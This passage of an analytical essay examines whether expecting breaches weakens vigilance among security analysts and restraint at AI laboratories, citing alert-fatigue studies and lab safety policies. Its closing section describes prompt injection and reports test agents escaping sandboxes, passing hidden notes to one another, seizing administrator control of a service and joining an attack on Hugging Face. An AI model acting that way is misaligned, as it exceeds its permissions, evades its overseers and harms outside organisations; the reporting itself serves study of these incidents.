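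If rational fatalism is right, budget holders who learn that the risk is higher than they thought should spend more if their original estimate was low and less if it was very high. If expecting breaches improves preparation, a higher forecast should raise spending on backups and detection whatever the original estimate was. Budget holders who think no precaution works should respond only to evidence about precautions. If incentives explain most of the underinvestment, forecasts should affect spending much less than the share of the loss the company bears. Learned helplessness among analysts would be harder to detect this way, but slow patching at companies with growing budgets would be a warning sign.

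The experiment would need to be large. If the standard deviation of budget growth across companies is 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. But in Malawi, only the most pessimistic tenth of people reversed their behavior. If the same is true of executives, the insurer would need about 1,400 companies in each group to detect the reversal, and researchers running a smaller trial could easily miss it and conclude that fatalism doesn't exist.

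## Whether defenders who expect breaches watch less closely

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals of danger, and researchers measure it by what people detect and how often they look. Security spending is a poor measure of it, because a company can buy better monitoring software and hire more analysts while each analyst looks less carefully at what the software finds.

An analyst who receives an alert can escalate it (pass it on for investigation) or dismiss it. Escalating a real attack is a hit, dismissing one is a miss, and escalating something harmless is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the analyst escalates, and precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. Researchers need both measures, because an analyst who escalates everything has a perfect hit rate but filters nothing out. The time between deliberate checks also matters,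 because some intrusions set off no alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose monitoring software examines a million events a day, and ten of them belong to attacks. It flags 90% of the attack events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Analysts then receive 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. In general,

P(attack | alert) = hr / (hr + f(1 − r))

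where r is the share of events that belong to attacks, h the chance that the software flags an attack event, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. When r is tiny, even a small f swamps the real alerts. At five minutes each, these alerts would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could flag only about one harmless event in 110,000.

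Layman and Roden (2023) note in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* that Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000. They cite research in which more than 90% of alarms from typical systems were false, and in many cases up to 99%.

### Attacks that people rarely see

People also tend to miss a larger share of things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested it with malicious emails. After a short training session, about 30 students each handled 300 emails as an office worker might, downloading attachments, replying, or reporting anything suspicious. They knew the study was about phishing (emails that trick people into opening malware or giving away passwords), according to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), but not how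 many of the emails were malicious. The share was 1% for some students and 5% or 20% for others.

Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so a drop from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as a drop from 20% to 10%.

In the experiment, people who saw more attacks caught a larger share of them. This counts against a simple version of fatalism, in which more attacks make people give up. An analyst may have been more likely to recognize an intrusion in October 2026 than in a quiet month.

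The sample was very small, though, as Kaspersky cautions in *Phishing psychology* (2019). A student at the 1% rate saw only three malicious emails, so if the groups were about equal in size, the most striking result rests on around 30 such emails in total. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to reproduce the result with real emails, and more of them, at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in miss rates. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, did find that people were worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare, but their participants performed close to chance in all three experiments.

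An experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden describe, suggests that practice explains part of the effect. Two groups trained on simulated network alarms. Real attacks made up 52% of the alarms for one group and 12% for the other. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more attacks in training caught more of the real attacks and raised fewer false alarms, so its members had become better at recognizing attacks, not just more suspicious.

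### What false alarms do to an analyst

Layman and Roden asked 51 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington to act as junior analysts and judge 50 alarms each. Every alarm was about an account that had logged in from two distant places, such as Seattle and Moscow, less than two hours apart. Some had innocent explanations, such as a user's connection running through a server in another country. The volunteers didn't learn whether their answers were right. One group's alarms included 25 real attacks, and the other's included 7.

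| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Median hit rate | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Average share of decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The large fall in precision is mostly due to the different mix of alerts. The second group had 43 false alarms, compared with 25 for the first, and far fewer real attacks. The averages imply that the first group wrongly escalated roughly 28% of its false alarms and the second group about 23%.

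The clearer change in behavior is that the second group took about 40% longer. One member reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat. So about 20 minutes of mostly false alarms seems to have made people slower but left them about as accurate. It may also have lowered their hit rate, which averaged 69% against 78% for the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven real attacks to find, a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected. Such a short task also can't show what years of false alarms do to someone.

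Layman and Roden also review experiments that come closer to testing belief. When researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, they acted on about that share of its warnings. When people could not check an alarm, they tended to act on all of its warnings or none. An analyst who has heard that 99% of alerts are false might therefore dismiss nearly all of them, while one who thinks attackers are already inside might take more of them seriously. On this evidence, distrusting the alarm threatens attention more than expecting a breach does.

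### Inside security operations centers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21 people across seven such centers. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false alarms at 99% and added that "we still have to look at them."

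Most of these alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software detects what it was built to detect but the cause is legitimate. One customer sold a "drop table", which the interviewee took to be a fold-down table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also a database command. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off, since a real attacker might use the same command.

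Defenders may miss a real attack because its alarm looks like the many harmless ones before it. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. New monitoring software detected the malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues think the alarm may have been met with skepticism, but one incident is not enough to tell how often that happens.

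Some of their evidence points the other way. Analysts who worked for outside customers tended to pass on too many alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Kokulu and colleagues had also found that analysts did not consider false alarms a significant problem. The disagreement may be partly over what counts as a false alarm, since an analyst can be overwhelmed by alarms about harmless activity and still say, correctly, that the software rarely makes mistakes.

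In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million alerts from five years at an American supercomputing center, along with 227 reports of true attacks from a 21-year period. Even if all 227 attacks had happened in those five years, there would have been about 500,000 alerts for each one, although a single attack can set off many alerts.

Analysts can learn to dismiss familiar alarms correctly without knowing what caused them. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center six cases based on alarms from their own systems. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. At least four of the six cases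 had harmless causes, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have been right at least two thirds of the time. An analyst with that habit would miss an attacker who imitates a routine event.

A center can reduce its workload by improving the rules that determine when monitoring software raises an alert, without asking anyone to concentrate harder. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules created much more work when they failed to limit repeated alerts or to separate successful attacks from failed ones. At a working center, better-designed rules reduced the workload while still covering the same threats.

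### How often people check

An intruder who sets off no alert stays hidden until someone looks. An experiment published in the journal Information Systems Frontiers in 2022 had people monitor a system for random intrusions, with a cost for each check and a cost for every moment an intruder went unnoticed. The best interval between checks is approximately

x = √(2αC₁/C₂)

where α is the average time between intrusions, C₁ the cost of a check, and C₂ the cost of each unit of time that an intruder stays hidden. The researchers chose costs that made the best interval 30 seconds, the same as the average time between intrusions, so that the intuitive answer was also the right one.

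Participants still departed from the formula. They changed how they checked after recent intrusions, although intrusions were random and didn't help predict the next one. They could also pay for extra security, and when their security increased, their monitoring got worse. This risk compensation was only partial, because the benefit of the extra security outweighed the harm from poorer monitoring. Some relaxation is sensible when protection makes intrusions rarer. Under the formula, halving their frequency lengthens the best interval between checks by about 41%.

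The formula also shows why two defenders who both expect a breach might behave differently. Suppose a company suffers an intrusion every 100 days on average, a thorough search costs $2,000, and each day an intruder stays hidden costs $10,000. The company should search about every 6 days, or about every 3 days if intrusions start coming every 25 days. A defender who merely expects more breaches therefore has a reason to look more often.

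A fatalistic defender doubts that finding the intruder helps. If they think each day of earlier discovery saves only $1,000, searching about every 20 days looks best to them at the original rate of intrusions. When intrusions come every 25 days, searching about every 10 days looks best, which is still less often than the company searched before the threat grew.

### The workload of October 2026

In *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026), people who respond to breaches described the month as exhausting. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint called it "the longest year of my life." Troy Bettencourt, who leads investigations at Palo Alto Networks, said cases one consultant could once have handled now needed teams of five to 20.

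Samantha Lewis's team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of purported exploits, many of which didn't work. For the team, a fake exploit is much like a false alarm, except that an analyst may need hours to rule it out. More attacks should make each alert more likely to be real, unless false reports grow just as fast. In the earlier example, ten times as many attack events would raise the real share of alerts from about 1% to 8%. If false reports also rose tenfold, the share would stay at about 1% and analysts would have ten times as much to read.

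The strain was already there in September, when Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026) reported on a survey of 1,800 people worldwide by the professional association ISACA. Of these, 68% said their job had become more stressful over the past five years, and 52% said they faced too much work or unrealistic expectations. The share who said that colleagues were leaving because of stress rose from 47% to 52% in a year. These answers measure stress, and people can find a job extremely stressful because they think it matters.

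Lewis came closest to despair when she said that the number of people needed to defend against the flood "starts to become entirely untenable." But she was describing a shortage of people, to explain why security companies are turning to AI and automation. It would be strange for them to do that if they thought defense was useless.

### Tiredness and fatalism

Too much work can reduce attention without changing what anyone believes. None of the following experiments gave participants a reason to think that resisting attacks was futile. In experiments with 977 people, researchers at Binghamton University had participants look for phishing messages while keeping work details or numbers in mind, and accuracy fell sharply when the memory load was high. Sarno and Neider found that a heavy load of email lowered accuracy when half of the messages were phishing. In a smaller experiment, 26 people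 managed 45 emails in half an hour. Those with a high workload spent half as long reading each email but did not click on significantly more phishing links overall.

*Human Performance in Security Operations*, by Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, uses a standard description of burnout with three parts: exhaustion, cynicism (a growing distance from the work) and inefficacy (the sense of not doing it well). A cynical analyst may sound like a fatalist. But analysts can be fatalistic without being exhausted, and an exhausted analyst can still believe that a careful look would catch the intruder, and feel guilty about not having the energy for it.

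The survey by Thimmaraju and colleagues suggests that defenders can be burned out without believing their efforts are pointless. Of 19 people involved in security operations, 18 of them chief information security officers, seven met the threshold for high personal burnout and six for high burnout from work. As a group, they also reported a strong sense of meaning and purpose, which people who thought their efforts were pointless would be unlikely to report. The evidence is limited, however, because respondents came from a conference in California and skipped so many questions that each burnout question got about seven answers on average. Thimmaraju and colleagues suspect that burnout makes security teams less effective, but they found no public data from security operations centers to test this.

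Exhaustion and fatalism need different remedies. Exhausted analysts need fewer alerts, more colleagues and time off. Fatalistic analysts need evidence that finding an intruder early limits the damage, such as a drill in which they do this themselves. A manager who confuses the two problems might schedule an extra drill for people who already work weekends, or give fatalistic analysts a week off, which won't change their outlook.

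A company could find out which problem it has by hiding harmless test attacks among its real alerts and recording how many each analyst escalates. It would then lighten the load for some randomly chosen analysts for two weeks. If they escalate more of the tests, the workload was at least part of the problem. If rested analysts still dismiss them, the company could show half of those analysts past cases in which a colleague saved a system by catching an attack early. An improvement in that half alone would point to fatalism. If nothing changes, the analysts may distrust the alarms, in which case the software needs fixing.

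### Handing the alerts to AI

Security companies hope that AI will take over much of this work, and its effect on attention probably depends on what it removes. A filter that blocks malicious emails makes them rarer in people's inboxes, so if the prevalence effect is real, people will miss a larger share of those that get through. Sawyer and Hancock called this a prevalence paradox and suggested that attackers could exploit it by attacking less often. Kaspersky proposes sending staff occasional simulated phishing emails to keep them alert. The idea is sensible, but Kaspersky sells a product that does this.

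Software that sorts alerts can have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI system reviews the 9 real and 1,000 false alerts from the earlier example and dismisses 95% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. The analysts now receive about 58 alerts a day, and roughly 14% are real instead of 1%. They have time to read each one properly, and they see real attacks often enough to stay in practice.

They also lose about one real attack a day among 950 correctly dismissed alerts. If they check 50 dismissed alerts at random each day, they will find only one or two of the 27 attacks that the system wrongly dismisses in a month. That is enough to show that the system makes mistakes, but only if somebody keeps checking month after month when nearly every check turns up nothing, which is the kind of tedious work the system was supposed to end.

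In an earlier survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 respondents agreed that a human must take part in detecting and first analyzing a possible attack, and most centers avoided automated decisions that could disrupt the business. By contrast, most leaders in ManageEngine's 2026 survey often acted on AI recommendations without checking them. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so they can't show that defenders have become more trusting of automation. Acting on a recommendation without checking it may also be reasonable if the tool is usually right and mistakes are easy to undo.

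In *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, Goldfarb (2026) warns that overreliance on AI could erode the critical thinking that teams need when there is no playbook. The study by Moosmann and colleagues suggests this concern is worth taking seriously, because analysts who can't explain why an alarm is false will struggle to notice when an AI system's explanation is wrong. But the analysts had that weakness without an AI system making the decisions, and a tool that showed them the actual cause of each alarm might reduce it.

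### Changing what people expect

The monitoring experiments varied the number of attacks, the share of false alarms, the workload and the amount of protection. They did not vary whether people thought a breach was inevitable or whether they thought finding one would help. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that overload and unreliable alarms can harm detection, but the claim that expecting a breach harms it is still an inference from other fields.

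The checking experiment would be easy to adapt to test whether fatalism reduces vigilance. In the first round, all participants would face frequent intrusions. Checks would stop the damage for half of them but only reveal the intruder for the rest. In the second round, participants would face the same intrusions, but checks would stop the damage for everyone, and the researchers would tell them so. Both groups would start this round expecting breaches, but only one would have learned that checking didn't help. If that group kept checking less often than the other, even after seeing its checks succeed, fatalism would have reduced its vigilance. If both groups soon checked equally often, the earlier difference would have been a sensible response to checks that didn't work.

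## Whether belief in inevitable AI progress weakens restraint at laboratories

An AI company defends its own systems, as a hospital does, but unlike a hospital it also decides whether to build the models that make attacks easier. If its staff think such models are coming whatever they do, they might neglect defense, as people at any company might. They might also lose their reason for restraint, which here means building more slowly, holding a model back or stopping.

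### "It was always going to be this way"

On October 22, 2026, the day after the PHP fix became public, Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that things would get a lot worse before they got better. He urged security leaders to ask their boards for help, "not for ai, for the basics," and thought they had to hold on for about 18 months. A user, hina ansari, replied that Clinton and his colleagues had created this monster and now wanted help cleaning it up. Clinton agreed, adding that "it was always going to be this way" and that they had tried to warn the world.

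In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the claim that the cybersecurity crisis would have happened regardless "extremely convenient", since it would mean that nobody at Anthropic is to blame. Häggström thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had seen the danger coming since at least early 2026, yet they kept training and releasing more capable models. They could have refrained instead of only warning people.

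Clinton wasn't fatalistic about defense. In August he had called for network isolation because there wouldn't be time to patch critical infrastructure, and asking a board to pay for basic security makes sense only if it works. He treated the threat as certain and preparation as urgent, as defenders do when they follow the "assume breach" rule. Unlike Clinton, though, most defenders who say that attackers are coming have no part in equipping them.

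Three short posts are weak evidence of what Clinton believes. He may have meant that some company would have built such models by now, or only that trouble was unavoidable once models could find flaws faster than people could fix them. He also works in security, and may have little influence over what Anthropic trains.

### What people mean by inevitable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable," according to Quartz. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

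According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks nobody can prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but governments and companies could delay it until 2040. Karpf (2026) goes further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others.

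Someone who believes powerful AI is certain to arrive, but that its timing and harm can still be changed, has good reasons for restraint. A year's delay would give defenders another year to patch vulnerabilities. A company can use inevitability to excuse building at full speed only if it also believes it can't affect when powerful AI arrives or how much harm it does.

### The careful company in front

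The best argument for continuing to develop AI doesn't depend on fatalism. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that AI companies can reduce risk through precautions that take time and resources, such as monitoring models more closely during training or waiting when a situation looks dangerous, but only if they have a lead. On this view, if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up, and then all of them would take more risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

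The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a similar strategy, which he calls plan C. The most careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, then use the lead to make it safer. In a reply to critics quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety.

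Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, while a less careful company might have sold it to anyone. Three months later, OpenAI's models were breaking into other companies' systems, so withholding Mythos Preview could not have kept such abilities from appearing elsewhere for long.

Whether a company does good by holding back depends on what its rivals do instead. Let H be the harm it would cause by going ahead, f the share of its missing work that rivals would do in its place, and k how harmful their version would be compared with its own. By holding back, it prevents harm of

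H(1 − fk)

The table uses invented figures, with H at $10 billion.

| Share of the gap that rivals fill (f) | Harm prevented if rivals are equally careful (k = 1) | Harm prevented if rivals' work is twice as harmful (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 25% | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $0 |
| 100% | $0 | −$10 billion |

If rivals are equally careful, restraint may achieve nothing, but it does no harm. It makes things worse only when f is greater than 1/k, so the argument holds only if rivals quickly fill the gap and are clearly more dangerous. A leading company might also do safety work that it could not do if it fell behind. If that work would prevent another $2 billion of harm, each figure in the table falls by $2 billion. At f = 50% and k = 1, restraint would then be worth $3 billion.

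Nobody knows the value of f. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026, which suggests that one laboratory can often replace another's work within months. But even if f eventually reaches 100%, rivals take time to catch up, so a company three months ahead can delay a dangerous ability by up to three months. The confidential PHP repairs in 2026 are an example of what defenders can do with a few months' notice.

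### Rivals who respond

The calculation resembles rational fatalism, except that the dangers an AI company can't remove are decisions by rivals who are watching what it does.

A laboratory that races because it believes its rivals will race can help make them do so. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence by doing so itself. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to pull other companies toward good practices but "also accelerates the field."

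Suppose a company's work would cause $10 billion of harm, and it expects that if it stops, rivals will replace 60% of that work with work that is twice as harmful. Stopping then seems to add $2 billion of harm. But suppose the company's presence in the race has also been pushing its rivals to do extra work, equal to 20% of its own, which they would drop if it stopped. The net share that rivals replace, f, is then 40%, and stopping prevents $2 billion of harm. A company that treats its rivals' speed as fixed would miss this effect and wrongly continue.

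Amodei's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, depends on rivals responding to Anthropic. He gives recruitment as an example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. It would be odd if rivals copied Anthropic's good practices but ignored it when it slowed down. He could fairly answer that copying a practice helps them recruit, while slowing down costs them money. But then restraint depends on incentives, which can change.

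Every company can also make the same argument at once. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) argues that plan C is nearly the same in practice as openly domineering talk of winning the race. In both, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. Suppose four equally careful companies would each cause $10 billion of harm, and the others would fully replace any that stopped. Each company correctly concludes that stopping alone would prevent no harm, but if all four stopped, they would prevent $40 billion of harm.

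Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The usual way out is an agreement, but a company can also test whether the others will follow if it pauses alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its work on making models more capable, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody joins it.

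In the example of four companies, suppose a failed trial of this kind costs the world $1 billion because the careful company loses ground. The trial is worth running if the chance that all the other companies follow is more than 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. This assumes the company cares about everyone's losses. A company that counts only its own revenue would want much better odds.

Some critics think the calculation addresses the wrong question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the rule that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. On this view, f matters less, because a factory that poisons a river is responsible for the poison even if another factory would have used the same site. The competition argument can show that a company makes little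 difference to the total harm without showing that it bears no responsibility for its part. Häggström objects to Clinton's answer for this reason.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Both companies have written this kind of reasoning into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones, because such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could lower it.

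Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. This is the reasoning of rational fatalism, though Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

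Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to doing the latter alone.

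| Policy | What competitors do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own if this adds no meaningful risk, but must announce it and stay more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | One passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation |
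| Anthropic, July 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delays as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All those with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Matches or exceeds their safety, and delays if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

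"Highly capable" here means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Under the 2025 clauses, a competitor's bad behavior could release Anthropic from a promise. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are far behind or well behaved. None of the policy's three promises requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a close race is normal. Anthropic also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a clause applies.

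The policy still leaves room for restraint. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses don't cover, and it added public risk reports and outside reviews of them. But it made the change before the problem had occurred, as it acknowledges in the policy, because it considered the problem likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic prepared for careless competitors partly by giving up a commitment, whereas defenders who assume a breach usually prepare by adding protection.

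An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Mowshowitz asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If other companies reason that way, Anthropic will have helped make its prediction about its competitors come true.

The rewrite is probably the best evidence that expecting others to build advanced AI weakens restraint, because Anthropic gives that as the reason. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race in September 2026 and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with that much to gain from continuing might cite its competitors whatever it believed about them. Similarly, a company whose customers bear the cost of a breach may underinvest in security without being fatalistic.

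Amodei also has other reasons for opposing a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others would do. If every competitor verifiably stopped, a company that kept building only because of competition should be glad to stop too, while one that mainly wanted the benefits or the revenue would look for a reason to continue.

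### A delay of six weeks

Companies do sometimes slow down without waiting for others. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its model training. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', but left limits on speed to industry-wide coordination.

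Then on November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, which means getting it to behave as intended. No incident prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in such a close race. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

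The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements once training starts, which makes up for most of the lost time.

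*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to study waiting periods before companies use new AI models for research. The table assumes that companies wait every time throughout the period of rapid progress, which goes well beyond Anthropic's experiment.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
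| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks until AI does all AI research, and 4 weeks until it does nearly all office work | 37 days until superintelligence |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones | 126 days until superintelligence, for a wait of 60 days |

These estimates aren't independent, because both come from the same model of a process nobody has observed. If they are even roughly right, though, the measures fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down could provide. Gould and Bostock give much the same explanation as Lifland. During a waiting period, researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

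### Why both sides can use the same facts

Amodei's defenders can cite the delay as proof that a company can expect others to build powerful AI and still hold back. Nothing in the published clauses obviously required Anthropic to wait, and it gave up six weeks in a race where it thinks a few months separate the leaders. His defenders can also cite the estimate of two to three days to argue that one company gains very little by acting alone, so the industry needs the common rules Amodei is asking for.

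Critics can use the same estimate to argue that Anthropic gave up almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reasons similarly that if AI goes through six more generations before people lose control of it, repeating the 14-day wait each time would delay that loss by 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Critics can also cite the delay itself against the excuse that Anthropic can't slow down, because it proves that the company can when it chooses to.

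The estimate is weak evidence that AI progress is inevitable. Lifland attributes the short delay of two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, to Anthropic's continued research rather than to competitors filling the gap. A company that also stopped this research would probably delay dangerous capabilities for longer, though how much longer would depend on its competitors.

It is also a poor measure of whether the delay did any good. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its behavior. If that work succeeds, the next model could be much safer even though it arrives only a few days later. A longer delay would not have helped by itself if the work fails. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will succeed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) that companies needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns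 instead of ad hoc ones.

Not all the critics want one company to stop regardless of the consequences. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei's plans also depend on competitors, but he would keep building and slow down further once others agree, whereas Lifland would stop first and then see what they do.

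Amodei said the delayed training run would start in January. If Anthropic hasn't met its new standard by then, it will have to choose between waiting longer and going ahead for fear of falling behind competitors. That choice would be better evidence of how much that fear weakens its restraint than the six weeks it has already given up.

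## Whether warning signs are becoming routine at AI laboratories

Staff at a laboratory that keeps building because it fears its rivals still see the danger, but they might stop seeing it if their models misbehave week after week without terrible consequences. The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay, that AI companies risked repeating the cultural failures that led to the Challenger accident.

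### Rehberger's warning

Rehberger points out that large language models don't always follow instructions, and that an attacker can mislead them by hiding commands in a web page or email they read, a trick known as prompt injection. Companies let the models' output trigger important actions anyway. This usually goes well, and companies then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

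Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, shared the worry and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. In *Feeding on Garbage*, the blogger wonro agreed that it is risky for agents to rely on such output.

AI incidents made headlines in 2026, though most did not involve prompt injection. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organizations. Willison (2026) wrote, "It happened again," and found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

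Rehberger is right that a run of good luck is weak evidence of safety. But normalization of deviance requires more than trusting an unreliable tool. At NASA, flights breached a standard, officials accepted the damage, and later reviews took that acceptance as their starting point. A company that never had a rule about what AI agents may do can't have drifted from one, and it needs to write one. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic have published enough about their incidents to check whether each of the steps seen at NASA occurred.

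### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had a clear standard for the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to reach the open internet or each other.

For weeks, the agents had been leaving each other notes and accessing the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first note to May 12. The agents left the notes in an internal service that supplied them with software, and by May 26 they were using the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May.

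On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders didn't discover this until July 5, after heavy use by the agents had knocked the service offline. They rebuilt it, closed the flaws they had found, and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

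About 1,200 agents eventually used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

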